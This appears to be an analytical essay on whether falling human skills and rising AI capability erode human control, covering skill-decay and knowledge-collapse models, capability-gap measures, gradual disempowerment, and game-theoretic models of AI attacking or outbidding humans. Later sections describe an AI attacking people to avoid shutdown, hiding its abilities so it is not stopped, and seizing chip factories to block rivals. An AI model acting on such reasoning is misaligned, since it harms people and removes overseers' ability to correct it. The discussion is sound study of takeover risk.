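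The researchers simulated 100 people using AI of different capabilities, where 1 is the level of a human expert. People kept more than 80 percent of their full capability when AI capability was below 0.80, 59 percent when it was 0.85, 16 percent at 0.90, and less than 5 percent at 0.95. The name comes from ecology, where giving prey more food can destabilize both prey and predator populations.

Recovery is slow in the model because it assumes that people need some of a skill to learn more of it. Someone with no skill can start learning only because of the constant ε, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01. With no delegation, a person at half of full capability learns about 25 times as fast as a person at zero. Park and colleagues therefore say that a society that delegated its work for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover.

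That conclusion is hard to reconcile with how children learn. Every child starts out unable to read or do algebra, and most learn within a few years because they can get the knowledge from teachers and books. Raising ε to 0.25 cut the recovery time by almost two-thirds. Children's learning suggests that this higher value is more realistic for any skill that schools can still teach, though perhaps not for one that nobody has practiced for decades.

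In Park and colleagues' model, newcomers steadily replace some of the simulated people and start with the population's average capability, so a decline among adults lowers the starting point of the young. When the researchers instead started all newcomers at half of full capability, the population still became dependent on AI, but more slowly. In this model, therefore, passing the loss on speeds up the decline but doesn't cause it.

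In the model, people lost less capability when they were required to do some tasks without AI. With AI at 0.90, requiring this for 20 percent of tasks raised their final capability from 0.159 to 0.305, and requiring it for 40 percent raised it to 0.528. Park and colleagues describe the 20 percent result as preserving 92 percent more capability, which is correct but makes the result sound better than it is, since people still lost about 70 percent of what they could have had.

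#### Evidence for the threshold

Park and colleagues calculate that AI passed the threshold some time ago. They divided AI systems' scores on four tests, including medical and bar exams, by those of human experts. The ratio was 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. They treat these figures as upper limits because AI often does better on exams than at real work.

The data used to set the model's rates of forgetting don't suit that purpose well. One rate comes from the Turkish mathematics lessons, but those students were learning new material, so their lower scores don't measure how fast people forget. Park and colleagues also treated a finding that 38 percent of pilots failed a task as a 38 percent loss of capability, although most of the pilots passed.

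They also fitted the model to PISA mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet access as a stand-in for delegation. The model accounted for 95 percent of the variation in scores. Much of that may come from lasting differences between countries, such as Finland scoring well above Indonesia in every round. Internet access also rose almost everywhere during those years, as did many other things that could affect scores. Almost all the data predate chatbots, so they can't show a threshold in AI capability.

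Park and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is a hypothesis from their equations that hasn't been observed. In the simplified equations without random variation, people can remain fully capable until AI reaches 1.0, so 0.85 also depends on how chance is simulated. A good test would compare the same skill in workplaces whose AI tools differ in quality. The model predicts little loss with mediocre tools and a sudden large loss with slightly better ones. Researchers could then remove the tools and see whether people relearn the skill in months or remain stuck.

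### When a society stops adding to what it knows

A generation can also inherit less knowledge because the previous one discovered and recorded less. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this possibility in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms.

A doctor who investigates a puzzling case learns about the patient and adds a little to the profession's general knowledge. The doctor investigates mainly to help the patient, while the added knowledge mostly benefits others. If AI can diagnose the patient, the doctor has less reason to investigate, so the profession learns less. Its general knowledge then goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear. Under the model's assumption that advice about a particular case is worthless to someone without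 the general knowledge to use it, people can eventually make worse decisions even though AI gives them excellent advice.

Knowledge can collapse completely if people cut their effort sharply when the reward for it falls. Economists call this response an elasticity, and an elasticity of 4 means that a 1 percent smaller reward reduces effort by about 4 percent. In the model, 4 is the critical value. Once knowledge is already scarce, halving it reduces the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, people reduce their effort only to a half, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they reduce it to an eighth, which is too little, so knowledge keeps shrinking.

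When the elasticity is above 4, a society that starts with enough general knowledge can keep it if AI is only moderately accurate. Beyond a certain accuracy, that knowledge disappears no matter how much the society started with. When the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge does not disappear, but more accurate AI still reduces it. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that people would be best off with AI of limited accuracy, and that better ways of sharing human knowledge would always help.

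Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that nobody has measured the elasticity that the collapse depends on. It probably varies a lot between fields. Doctors and lawyers have to train for years whether or not AI could answer their questions. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) says that AI would erode knowledge in such professions without eliminating it. People who learn only to solve an immediate problem, such as a broken spreadsheet, may stop learning much more readily.

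Kallel and El Louadi also object to the basic model's assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. This is already false in some fields. For example, AlphaFold has predicted protein structures that biologists use in their work. Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to cover the case where AI produces some general knowledge by itself. The stock of this knowledge then never falls to zero, although more accurate personal advice still lowers it. AI could also help people share what they learn, for instance by turning a programmer's quick fix into a clear guide for others.

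The assumption that advice is useless without understanding is doubtful too. A patient who takes the right pill can get better without knowing how it works. The assumption is more reasonable for a doctor who has to adapt a treatment when the patient reacts badly.

Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model's conclusions about stability would change if it included overlapping generations. In the model, each generation chooses once how hard to learn and is then replaced. In real families and workplaces, someone who learned a skill before AI can teach it to people forty years younger, which gives a society decades to notice that the skill is disappearing.

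The best evidence that people are contributing less comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. According to Kallel and El Louadi, a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT came out, relative to similar sites where ChatGPT was restricted or less useful. Programmers may be solving as many new problems as before but discussing them in private chats. That would deprive others of the answers, but it wouldn't mean programmers had stopped learning.

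Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring how strongly people respond to AI by studying organizations that introduce it at different times, and tracking how much each person contributes publicly and how many stop contributing. This would measure the response over a few years, but people might adapt over a longer period. It also wouldn't test the model's most distinctive prediction, that people's decisions eventually get worse while AI's advice about individual cases keeps getting better. Testing that would require tracking the outcomes of decisions, such as how many patients recover, in fields where people have largely stopped learning for themselves.

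## How a wider gap would affect human control

The sixth step of the argument is that the gap between people and AI widens because people decline while AI improves. Even if each generation passed its losses on to the next, human decline might account for only a small part of that gap. The gap's effect on human control depends on what people can do with AI and through their institutions, as well as on what they can do alone.

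### Three different gaps

The size of the capability gap depends on what the AI is compared with. For example, a researcher could compare a program that reads medical scans with a radiologist working alone, with a radiologist who also has the program, or with a whole hospital, which has many specialists, patient records, other AI systems and the authority to stop using the program.

These gaps can change separately. When the program improves, its lead over a radiologist working alone grows, but a radiologist who uses it improves too. But Margondai and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments as evidence that a person and an AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. Most of those experiments predate today's leading models, and many used much simpler AI.

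A small gap in accuracy between the program and its user also doesn't guarantee that the user has control. A radiologist who approves whatever the program recommends will be as accurate as the program but will have no real control over the diagnosis.

How AI compares with institutions matters more for human control than how it compares with individuals. An aviation regulator has many experts and legal authority, so it can ground an airliner that no single inspector fully understands. An institution could likewise restrict an AI that outperforms each of its employees, but only if someone notices the harm the AI does and the institution is willing to act.

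### Why no single number measures the gap

IQ only ranks people against each other, so it can't measure how far ahead a machine is. Any single score would also summarize an AI's abilities poorly. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but an AI can be excellent at one task and bad at another that people find easier.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compared AI with a well-educated adult. They divided thinking into ten domains, based on the theory behind most modern intelligence tests, and made each worth 10 points. An AI that matched the adult in every domain would score 100. They scored two OpenAI models, both now out of date:

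| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The totals show fast progress, but they hide the zero for storing memories. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that adding up the domain scores lets an AI make up for a missing ability with points from other domains, and doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent. Jolakoski and colleagues reduce the ten domains to two, fluid and crystallized intelligence, which makes their model easier to analyze but hides even more of the unevenness.

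The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so the test can't measure how far AI has pulled ahead of people. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, and a later model that could prove new theorems would get the same 10 points.

More recent models are still uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Almost three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

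The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it makes AI look less reliable than a random set of easy questions would. But Kelly and colleagues also cite AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on Navier–Stokes, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluid flow. Few people who could do such work would fail an easy question like counting coffee mugs.

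Small error rates also matter more in longer tasks. If an AI gets each step right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will finish four steps without a mistake 89 percent of the time, but twenty steps only 54 percent of the time.

### Which side is moving faster

Suppose average IQ fell for thirty years at 5 points a decade, roughly the rate among German students. The total drop would be 15 points, or one standard deviation, so the average person would score about as well as someone at the 16th percentile today. This assumption is pessimistic, since the Norwegian decline was less than 2 points a decade and a change in the test may explain much of the German one.

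A fall of that size would reduce the number of very high scorers by the largest proportion. About 2.3 percent of people, or one in 44, now score above 130. If the whole distribution shifted down by 15 points, only about 0.13 percent, or one in 740, would score that high.

AI is changing much faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's AI agents completed research tasks without help. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks its researchers give the agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

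IQ points and success rates are different units, but an extreme case allows a rough comparison. Suppose people went from completing all of these research tasks to completing none of them over thirty years, a far larger decline than a 15-point fall in IQ would cause. Their success rate would fall by 3.3 percentage points a year. OpenAI's agents gained 23 percentage points in seven months, or 39 a year, which is about twelve times as fast as the human decline. If half of that gain came from a change in the tasks, the agents would still be improving about six times as fast as people were declining.

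AI progress is therefore driving the change in the gap, and even a severe decline in human intelligence would add little to it. Human decline would be a major factor only if AI stopped improving for decades while human intelligence kept falling.

Margondai and colleagues point out that where AI is still behind people, its progress narrows the gap. They cite, for example, the research group METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019. On that measure, AI was behind skilled professionals but catching up. If people got worse at those tasks, the gap would close even sooner. It would widen only after AI had overtaken them.

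### Why unaided ability may still matter

Even if a decline in human intelligence barely changes the gap, it could weaken people's control over AI, because someone has to judge whether an AI's work is good enough to use. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

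*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test of this kind of judgment. Researchers gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days to answer them. The papers' original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas but quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data. AI reviewers had caught many of the same problems, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

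The human reviewers knew AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But their expertise probably helped them recognize bad research that looked finished. A person who had always relied on AI for research might lack that expertise.

If AI improves enough, fewer mistakes can get through even as people get worse at catching them. Suppose an AI makes serious mistakes in 100 of every 1,000 reports and an expert catches 80 of them, which leaves 20. Years later, a better AI makes serious mistakes in only 20 of every 1,000 reports, and a less skilled expert catches half, which leaves 10. This is less reassuring if the remaining mistakes are more harmful, or if the AI has moved on to work whose error rate nobody knows.

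Tools can also let people check work they couldn't do themselves. A mathematician who can't follow a long AI proof can run it through a proof checker, and then only has to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted to prove. But programs like this can't check some judgments, such as whether a new pension law is fair.

Gutoreva and colleagues warn of a "hollowed mind", in which a person still seems productive but has lost the understanding needed to control their own tools. They don't measure how common this is, but the experiments on AI and learning suggest that it's a real possibility for particular skills. Those skills probably matter more than a few IQ points for checking AI's work, because spotting an error often takes specific knowledge.

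The effect on voting is harder to judge, because voters have never understood most of what their governments do and rely on results, journalists, parties and people they trust. A modest fall in average ability might matter less than whether those sources remain independent of AI. If someone asks a chatbot whether the government is using AI well, the less they know, the less able they are to check its answer.

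### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control because institutions stop needing them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen without any AI rebelling or seizing power.

In their view, institutions serve people partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't function without human labor and thought. A government that depends on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to build schools. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police officers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

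If AI can do the work of employees, officials and soldiers, institutions have less reason to look after people. People also have less power to pressure institutions deliberately, because a strike achieves little when the employer can run the business without the strikers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, and most people get their spending money from work. If wages disappear, companies will have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

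Kulveit and colleagues think that taxing AI companies to give everyone an income would solve one problem but worsen another, because citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed them. They also expect competition to make the process hard to stop. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that limits AI may fall behind its rivals.

Their main real-world comparison is with "rentier states", which get much of their income from resources such as oil and so rely less on taxing their citizens. Such governments have less need to respond to their citizens. Norway is a counterexample, since it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and it remained one. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so it doesn't show what would happen in a state that didn't need its citizens for any of these roles.

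#### Where falling ability fits in

Human skills could decline through what Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". If companies and students expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to spend money or time on training for it. Fewer people then have the skill, which gives companies another reason to use AI. People who understand less would also find it harder to question an AI's decisions or take a task back.

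The rest of the argument doesn't depend on human intelligence declining. Hand weavers lost their livelihoods to power looms without getting worse at weaving. People could likewise become unnecessary to institutions while their IQ scores stayed the same or rose, if AI did the work better or more cheaply.

The need for human labor also limits how far human ability is likely to decline. If companies and governments still depended on people's thinking, they would suffer from a decline and have a strong incentive to improve schools or restrict AI in classrooms. That incentive weakens once AI can replace those people. A decline is therefore more likely to persist after people have lost their economic importance, and it may be more a result of disempowerment than a cause of it.

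*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) includes skill loss in a mathematical model that estimates how many years remain before the loss of control becomes irreversible. The model assumes that human capacity erodes by 8 percent a year and that disuse causes a loss of 9 percent a year. The evidence for these rates is thin, so the model's estimates shouldn't be taken as forecasts. The paper partly bases the rates on studies it describes as finding skill losses of at least 10 percent a month, which would compound to about 72 percent a year, far above both assumed rates. Other studies it cites concern outsourcing and the memory of organizations.

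### Could people lose power and still be better off?

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain well off but lose most of their influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks critics of AI too often assume that relative disempowerment leads to absolute disempowerment.

In a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett objected that "disempowerment" could describe a world in which people receive less than 1 percent of income but live very well. If the economy became 1,000 times larger and people's share of income fell from 100 percent to 1 percent, their total income would be ten times as large.

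*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (Barnett, 2025) compares humanity with the European aristocracy, which lost its dominance during the Industrial Revolution. Many aristocrats stayed rich or became richer anyway, because most of the new wealth didn't come at their expense. Barnett also argues that AIs may deserve moral consideration, so a future in which they, rather than people, hold most of the power could still be good.

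In an online reply to Kulveit (2025), Barnett gives two more examples. Retired people live on savings, investments and government support without having to work. Every individual is also much weaker than the rest of society combined, but most people don't live in fear of being robbed or killed, because the law protects them.

#### How well the comparisons hold up

The history of the aristocracy supports Barnett's point about wealth, but Beren Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, uses the same history to argue that owning capital doesn't preserve a group's influence. The two arguments are compatible, since the aristocrats lost power while many of them kept their money. In France and Russia, however, revolutionaries took the property of many aristocrats and killed some of them.

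Retired people have protections that humanity might lack. They can vote, and younger workers have reason to support pensions because their parents are growing old and they expect to grow old themselves. An AI has no such reason to support pensions for humans. Laws that protect individuals work partly because many people with similar amounts of power want the same protection. AIs might value property rights among themselves without extending them to humans.

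Ian Turner, another participant in the discussion, asks whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because chimpanzees never had laws, courts or property for humans to inherit. People would start out controlling all three, and they also decide how to build and train AI. But the example shows that legal rights offer little protection if the stronger party has no reason to respect them.

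Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in the *Virginia Law Review* that the law could create such a reason. If AIs could make contracts, own property and sue for damages, they could make many small trades with humans that benefited both sides. Each side would then have more to lose from a conflict. This gives Barnett's view a plausible mechanism, but it works only if humans continue to have something worth trading, and human labor is less likely to be worth trading for as AI pulls ahead.

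#### Living on property

Barnett answers that people could trade land, businesses and investments. Turner objects that AIs would probably invest better than humans and could eventually own nearly everything. Suppose humans start with 99 percent of all wealth and earn 5 percent a year, while AIs start with 1 percent and earn 10 percent, and both reinvest everything. After a century, AIs would own about half of the total, but human wealth would have grown about 130-fold.

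So far, this supports Barnett. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that AIs could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. If the price of what people need rose by 7 percent a year in the same example, people would be 130 times wealthier after a century but able to buy only about 15 percent as much as before. Whether people can still afford food and housing matters more here than their investment returns.

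People could also hire AIs to invest for them, and human-owned wealth might then grow just as fast. In a reply to Barnett, Lukas Finnveden argues that AIs may never become rich. Humans start with all the wealth, and because anyone can copy an AI, competition between copies could push their wages down to the cost of running them. Aristocrats lost their share of wealth because other people earned wages, but AIs might not earn enough for the same to happen to humans.

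These arguments depend on property rights staying the same. Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, doubts that they would. If AIs outperformed people at every job, they would presumably also be better at political strategy and persuasion. People who could no longer earn a living might then be unable to defend the laws that let them live off their property, unless AIs cared about people.

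Barnett is right that people can lose relative power without becoming poorer. But the argument is less convincing about safety, because it relies on protections that people may be less able to enforce once they have lost that power. A decline in human intelligence would make enforcement even harder. A retired person who can't understand their accounts is an easy target for fraud, and so would be a population that owned the economy but couldn't tell whether its AI managers were honest.

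*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* presents a choice between keeping effective control while AI pulls further ahead and deliberately planning for a future that people don't control but that still goes well for them. The essay describes the second option as very hard to achieve, but Barnett is more optimistic about it.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, the heads of leading AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever give up control to AI. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios had reported that some Anthropic employees believed humans would and should safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. Anthropic disputed this account and said it trains its AI model, Claude, to preserve human control.

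In The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, says "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said curing cancer in exchange for people losing "all agency and control" was a terrible sales pitch. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. The newspaper also reported that in February Amodei had spoken of wanting to hand decisions to AI where lives or safety were at stake.

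In the post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei distinguishes between AI that governs and AI that does a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He argues that people shouldn't give up self-determination even if autocracy made better decisions than democracy, as its supporters have long claimed, and that the same applies to government by AI.

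The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues instead that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI, meaning one with the right goals, could be a grave mistake. But an AI that faithfully served a president's goals could help the president escape the control of voters and courts. Even an AI that served everyone well would leave people with little recourse if its goals later changed.

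All three executives run or help run companies that sell automation, so their statements are partly marketing. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that Amodei accused competitors of talking about human agency while still releasing more capable automation products. He acknowledged that Anthropic's approach to automating tasks was not fundamentally different from theirs.

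Amodei's distinction is clear for driving a car, but much of government also consists of tasks, such as deciding who qualifies for disability benefits, drafting regulations and choosing which companies to inspect. An agency could hand these over to AI one at a time, each for a good reason, until its elected head was approving decisions that nobody on the staff could explain. Amodei wants governments, companies, individuals and society as a whole to share the decisions about where AI should act alone. To do that well, they would need people who understood the work before AI took it over.

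## Whether a wider gap makes AI less dangerous to people

People could lose control over AI without coming to harm. Some even argue that a very wide gap would protect them:

1. An AI would attack people mainly because they threaten it, for instance because they could shut it down.
2. The further AI pulls ahead, the less people can threaten it.
3. A wider gap therefore makes an attack less likely, so people are safer.

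If this is right, a decline in human intelligence might make people safer still, because they would be even less able to threaten an AI.

### Versions of the argument

In *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that a superintelligent machine would have little reason to kill everyone. Doing so would be hard, and people would pose little threat to the machine, though starting a war would make them more of one. It would have little need to kill them for Earth's resources, because most resources are elsewhere in the universe. A patient machine that doesn't yet know what it will need from Earth would also have reason to leave the planet intact. Gans concedes that the machine might control people in other ways, perhaps without their noticing, so his argument applies only to killing.

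Another version of the argument is that machines could have less to fight over with people than two human nations have with each other, because their needs are different. Machines don't eat, drink or breathe, and they might do better in orbit, where sunlight is constant.

A third version of the argument is that near-equals fight because they want the same things and can hurt each other, while vastly unequal minds ignore each other. On this view, an AI slightly smarter than people is dangerous, but one that thinks a million times faster would take no more interest in people than people take in plankton.

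Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, attributes to Matthew Barnett the view that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) proposes giving AIs legal freedoms so that they can pursue their goals openly instead of deceiving people or escaping. This would make people less of a threat to AI without making people weaker.

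### A simple inequality

A wider gap could make AI more dangerous to people even as people become less of a threat to AI. Similarly, a truck is in less danger when it collides with a pedestrian than with another truck, but the pedestrian is in more danger than the other truck would be.

An inequality shows why both are possible. It is only an illustration, and nobody could measure its terms precisely. Suppose an AI removes people, by killing them or taking what they live on, if

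*T* + *R* > *C* + *V*

- *T* is the threat that people pose to the AI.
- *R* is the value to the AI of the resources that people hold or use, such as land and energy.
- *C* is the cost of removing them, including any damage they could do in return.
- *V* is the value of people to the AI, for instance as workers.

The argument for a wider gap relies on *T* getting smaller. But *C* gets smaller too, because weaker people are easier to defeat, and so does *V* if the AI can do their work itself. The result depends on which side of the inequality shrinks more. These invented numbers give one example of each outcome:

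| | *T* | *R* | *C* | *V* | Does the AI remove people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has little use for Earth, narrow gap | 50 | 2 | 30 | 15 | Yes (52 > 45) |
| AI has little use for Earth, wide gap | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | No (3 < 8) |
| AI has many uses for Earth, narrow gap | 30 | 20 | 50 | 15 | No (50 < 65) |
| AI has many uses for Earth, wide gap | 1 | 20 | 5 | 3 | Yes (21 > 8) |

A wider gap makes people safer in the top half of the table, where fear was the AI's main reason to attack. In the bottom half, people were protected by the losses the AI would suffer in a fight, and a wider gap removes that protection.

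If the gap keeps widening, *T*, *C* and the usefulness of people all approach zero. Even the AI with little use for Earth would then remove people, unless *R* also fell to zero or the AI valued people for some reason other than their usefulness.

*T* and *C* are also hard to separate. If people can destroy data centers, an AI has both a reason to attack people and a reason not to. A weapon that people could use only after an attack would raise *C* more than *T*. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) suggests a system of this kind, which would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Losing those chips might do serious harm to an AI and much less to people.

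### When shutdown is the only worry

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI whose only goal is to collect a reward at each time step. If it cooperates, people may shut it down at any step. If it attacks, it always wins, takes a one-time loss, and collects its reward from the next step on with no risk of shutdown.

Suppose the AI values a reward one step away at 99 percent of the same reward now. Saklakov's formula then gives the highest cost at which attacking still pays:

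| Chance of shutdown at each step | Attacking pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90 steps' reward |
| 1% | 49 steps' reward |
| 0.1% | 8 steps' reward |
| 0.01% | Attacking never pays |

The best formal argument that a wider gap is safer is that as people become less likely to shut an AI down, it has less reason to attack them, and eventually it has none.

But in the table, the reward an AI loses by attacking doesn't depend on the chance of shutdown, and a wider gap would probably lower both. Suppose the chance of shutdown falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The AI switches from cooperating to attacking if that loss falls from 60 steps' reward to 5, but from attacking to cooperating if it falls only from 40 to 10.

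The model also leaves out anything the AI could gain by taking resources. If controlling those resources raised its reward by 10 percent, the AI would gain by attacking whenever the attack lost it less than about 9 steps' worth of reward, even if it had no chance of being shut down.

### Harm that doesn't depend on fear

An AI that wasn't afraid of people could still harm them by using what they need. It could cover farmland with solar panels, outbid people for energy, or heat the planet by running its machines.

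Gans answers that resources are plentiful elsewhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, tests this idea with sunlight. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a hole for the light that reaches Earth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates that the AI would give up about 0.000000045 percent of the Sun's output, the same share as $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford $77 but has no reason to send it to any particular stranger. An AI that cared nothing for people would likewise have no reason to leave the hole.

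This is a good reply to the claim that the solar system's size alone would protect people, but it doesn't show that an AI would want all the sunlight. An AI with a modest goal, such as running one city's trains well, might have no use for more energy. Yudkowsky answers that companies make more money from AIs that pursue hard problems relentlessly. He says that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

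Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that most goals would make taking over the world worthwhile. Ruling the universe could in principle help someone find romance, but it would take far too much effort to consider. An AI trying to increase Amazon's market share might do better by selling more products than by killing the customers. Grace accepts that taking over would probably be easier for an AI than for a person, and asks how much easier. A wider gap makes it easier still, which weakens this reason for optimism.

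A more capable AI would also find it easier to avoid people, for example by mining asteroids. This would lower *R*, since Earth's resources are worth less to an AI that can easily get others. But Earth's resources would still be worth something, and if removing people took almost no effort, even a small gain could be reason enough to do it. The main question is whether the AI's goals would still give it a use for more resources once it had plenty.

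### People could build a rival

People who couldn't defeat an AI themselves might still build another AI that could. The size of this threat depends on their chips, data and technical knowledge, and other AIs could do most of the design. *T* could therefore stay high even if people were far less intelligent than the AI they threatened.

An AI with a wide enough lead might be able to stop people from building a rival AI without killing anyone. It could control the chip factories or watch every large data center. People would survive but be unable to replace an AI they disliked, and Gans's argument allows for this kind of control. The possibility of a rival is therefore a stronger reason to expect people to lose control than to expect them to die out.

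### The dangerous middle

Even if an extremely wide gap were safe, AI would first have to pass through a stage in which people could still threaten it and it had a realistic chance of defeating them. Salib and Goldstein call AIs at this stage "moderate-power", between weaker AIs that people can reliably control and "high-power" AIs that could reliably overpower humanity.

Salib and Goldstein model the middle range as a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. Each cell gives the AI's payoff and then the humans':

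| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If people ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If they attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same reasoning applies to people. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other.

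The result depends on assuming that a surprise attack yields more than peace. If war destroyed so much that a surprise attack yielded only 2,500, each side would do best to ignore the other, as long as it expected the other to do the same. Salib and Goldstein chose the harsher version partly because it is the hardest to solve.

If people expect a widening gap to leave them much weaker than AI in ten years, they may want to stop AI development now, while they still can. In Mohseni's model, they sometimes stop it even when both sides would have gained from continuing, because the AI can't credibly promise to treat them well once it is stronger. An AI that expects people to stop it also has reason to appear less capable than it is. Under some conditions, every highly capable AI in the model hides its abilities, including those that share human goals, so people might not know how wide the gap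 is.

Gans expects the gap to widen slowly, because an AI that upgraded itself would risk losing control of its successor. Slow widening would give people more time to prepare but keep both sides in the dangerous range for longer. Faster widening would leave less time to find out what the AI's goals are.

### What weaker people could bargain for

An AI that could win a war might still prefer a deal. Salib and Goldstein point out that if a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40 percent from fighting. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gave each side more than 40 percent.

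If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90 percent, it could expect 72 percent from a war and people could expect 8. Peace would still be better for both, but people would get somewhere between 8 and 28 percent. With a 99 percent chance of winning and only 2 percent of resources destroyed, people would get between 1 and 3 percent. A wider gap could thus leave them with very little even if nobody ever attacked. (A small share of a much larger economy might still make them richer, as Barnett argues.)

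*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) similarly warns that people can't enforce a cooperative arrangement once AI surpasses them. Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful. They think comparative advantage could keep trade worthwhile for both sides long after AI outperforms people at everything. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, while an accountant would need an hour and charge $300. Hiring the slower accountant still saves the lawyer money, because half an hour of her time is worth $500.

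An AI might hire people for the same reason, if its computing time were valuable enough. But people need energy to live, and if energy were what limited the AI, it might get more from using that energy itself than from employing them. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trade would fail in that case. Yudkowsky makes the same point using horses, since comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that a horse's work will be worth more than the hay it eats.

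#### Dependence matters more than the gap

Mohseni's model gives a condition under which an AI that doesn't care about people would still leave them as well off as they were before AI. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so that people need only 20 percent of all resources to live as well as before. The AI will accept an arrangement that gives them this much only if the share of its output that depends on their cooperation, plus the share they could destroy if talks failed, is more than 20 percent.

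Meeting this condition makes a good deal possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a tough bargainer could still pay people less.

This condition doesn't directly include the AI's capability. A vastly superior AI could still have reason to treat people well if it needed them for 30 percent of its output, while a slightly superior one might have no such reason if it needed nobody. Capability matters mainly because a more capable AI will probably need people less, which Mohseni assumes but doesn't prove.

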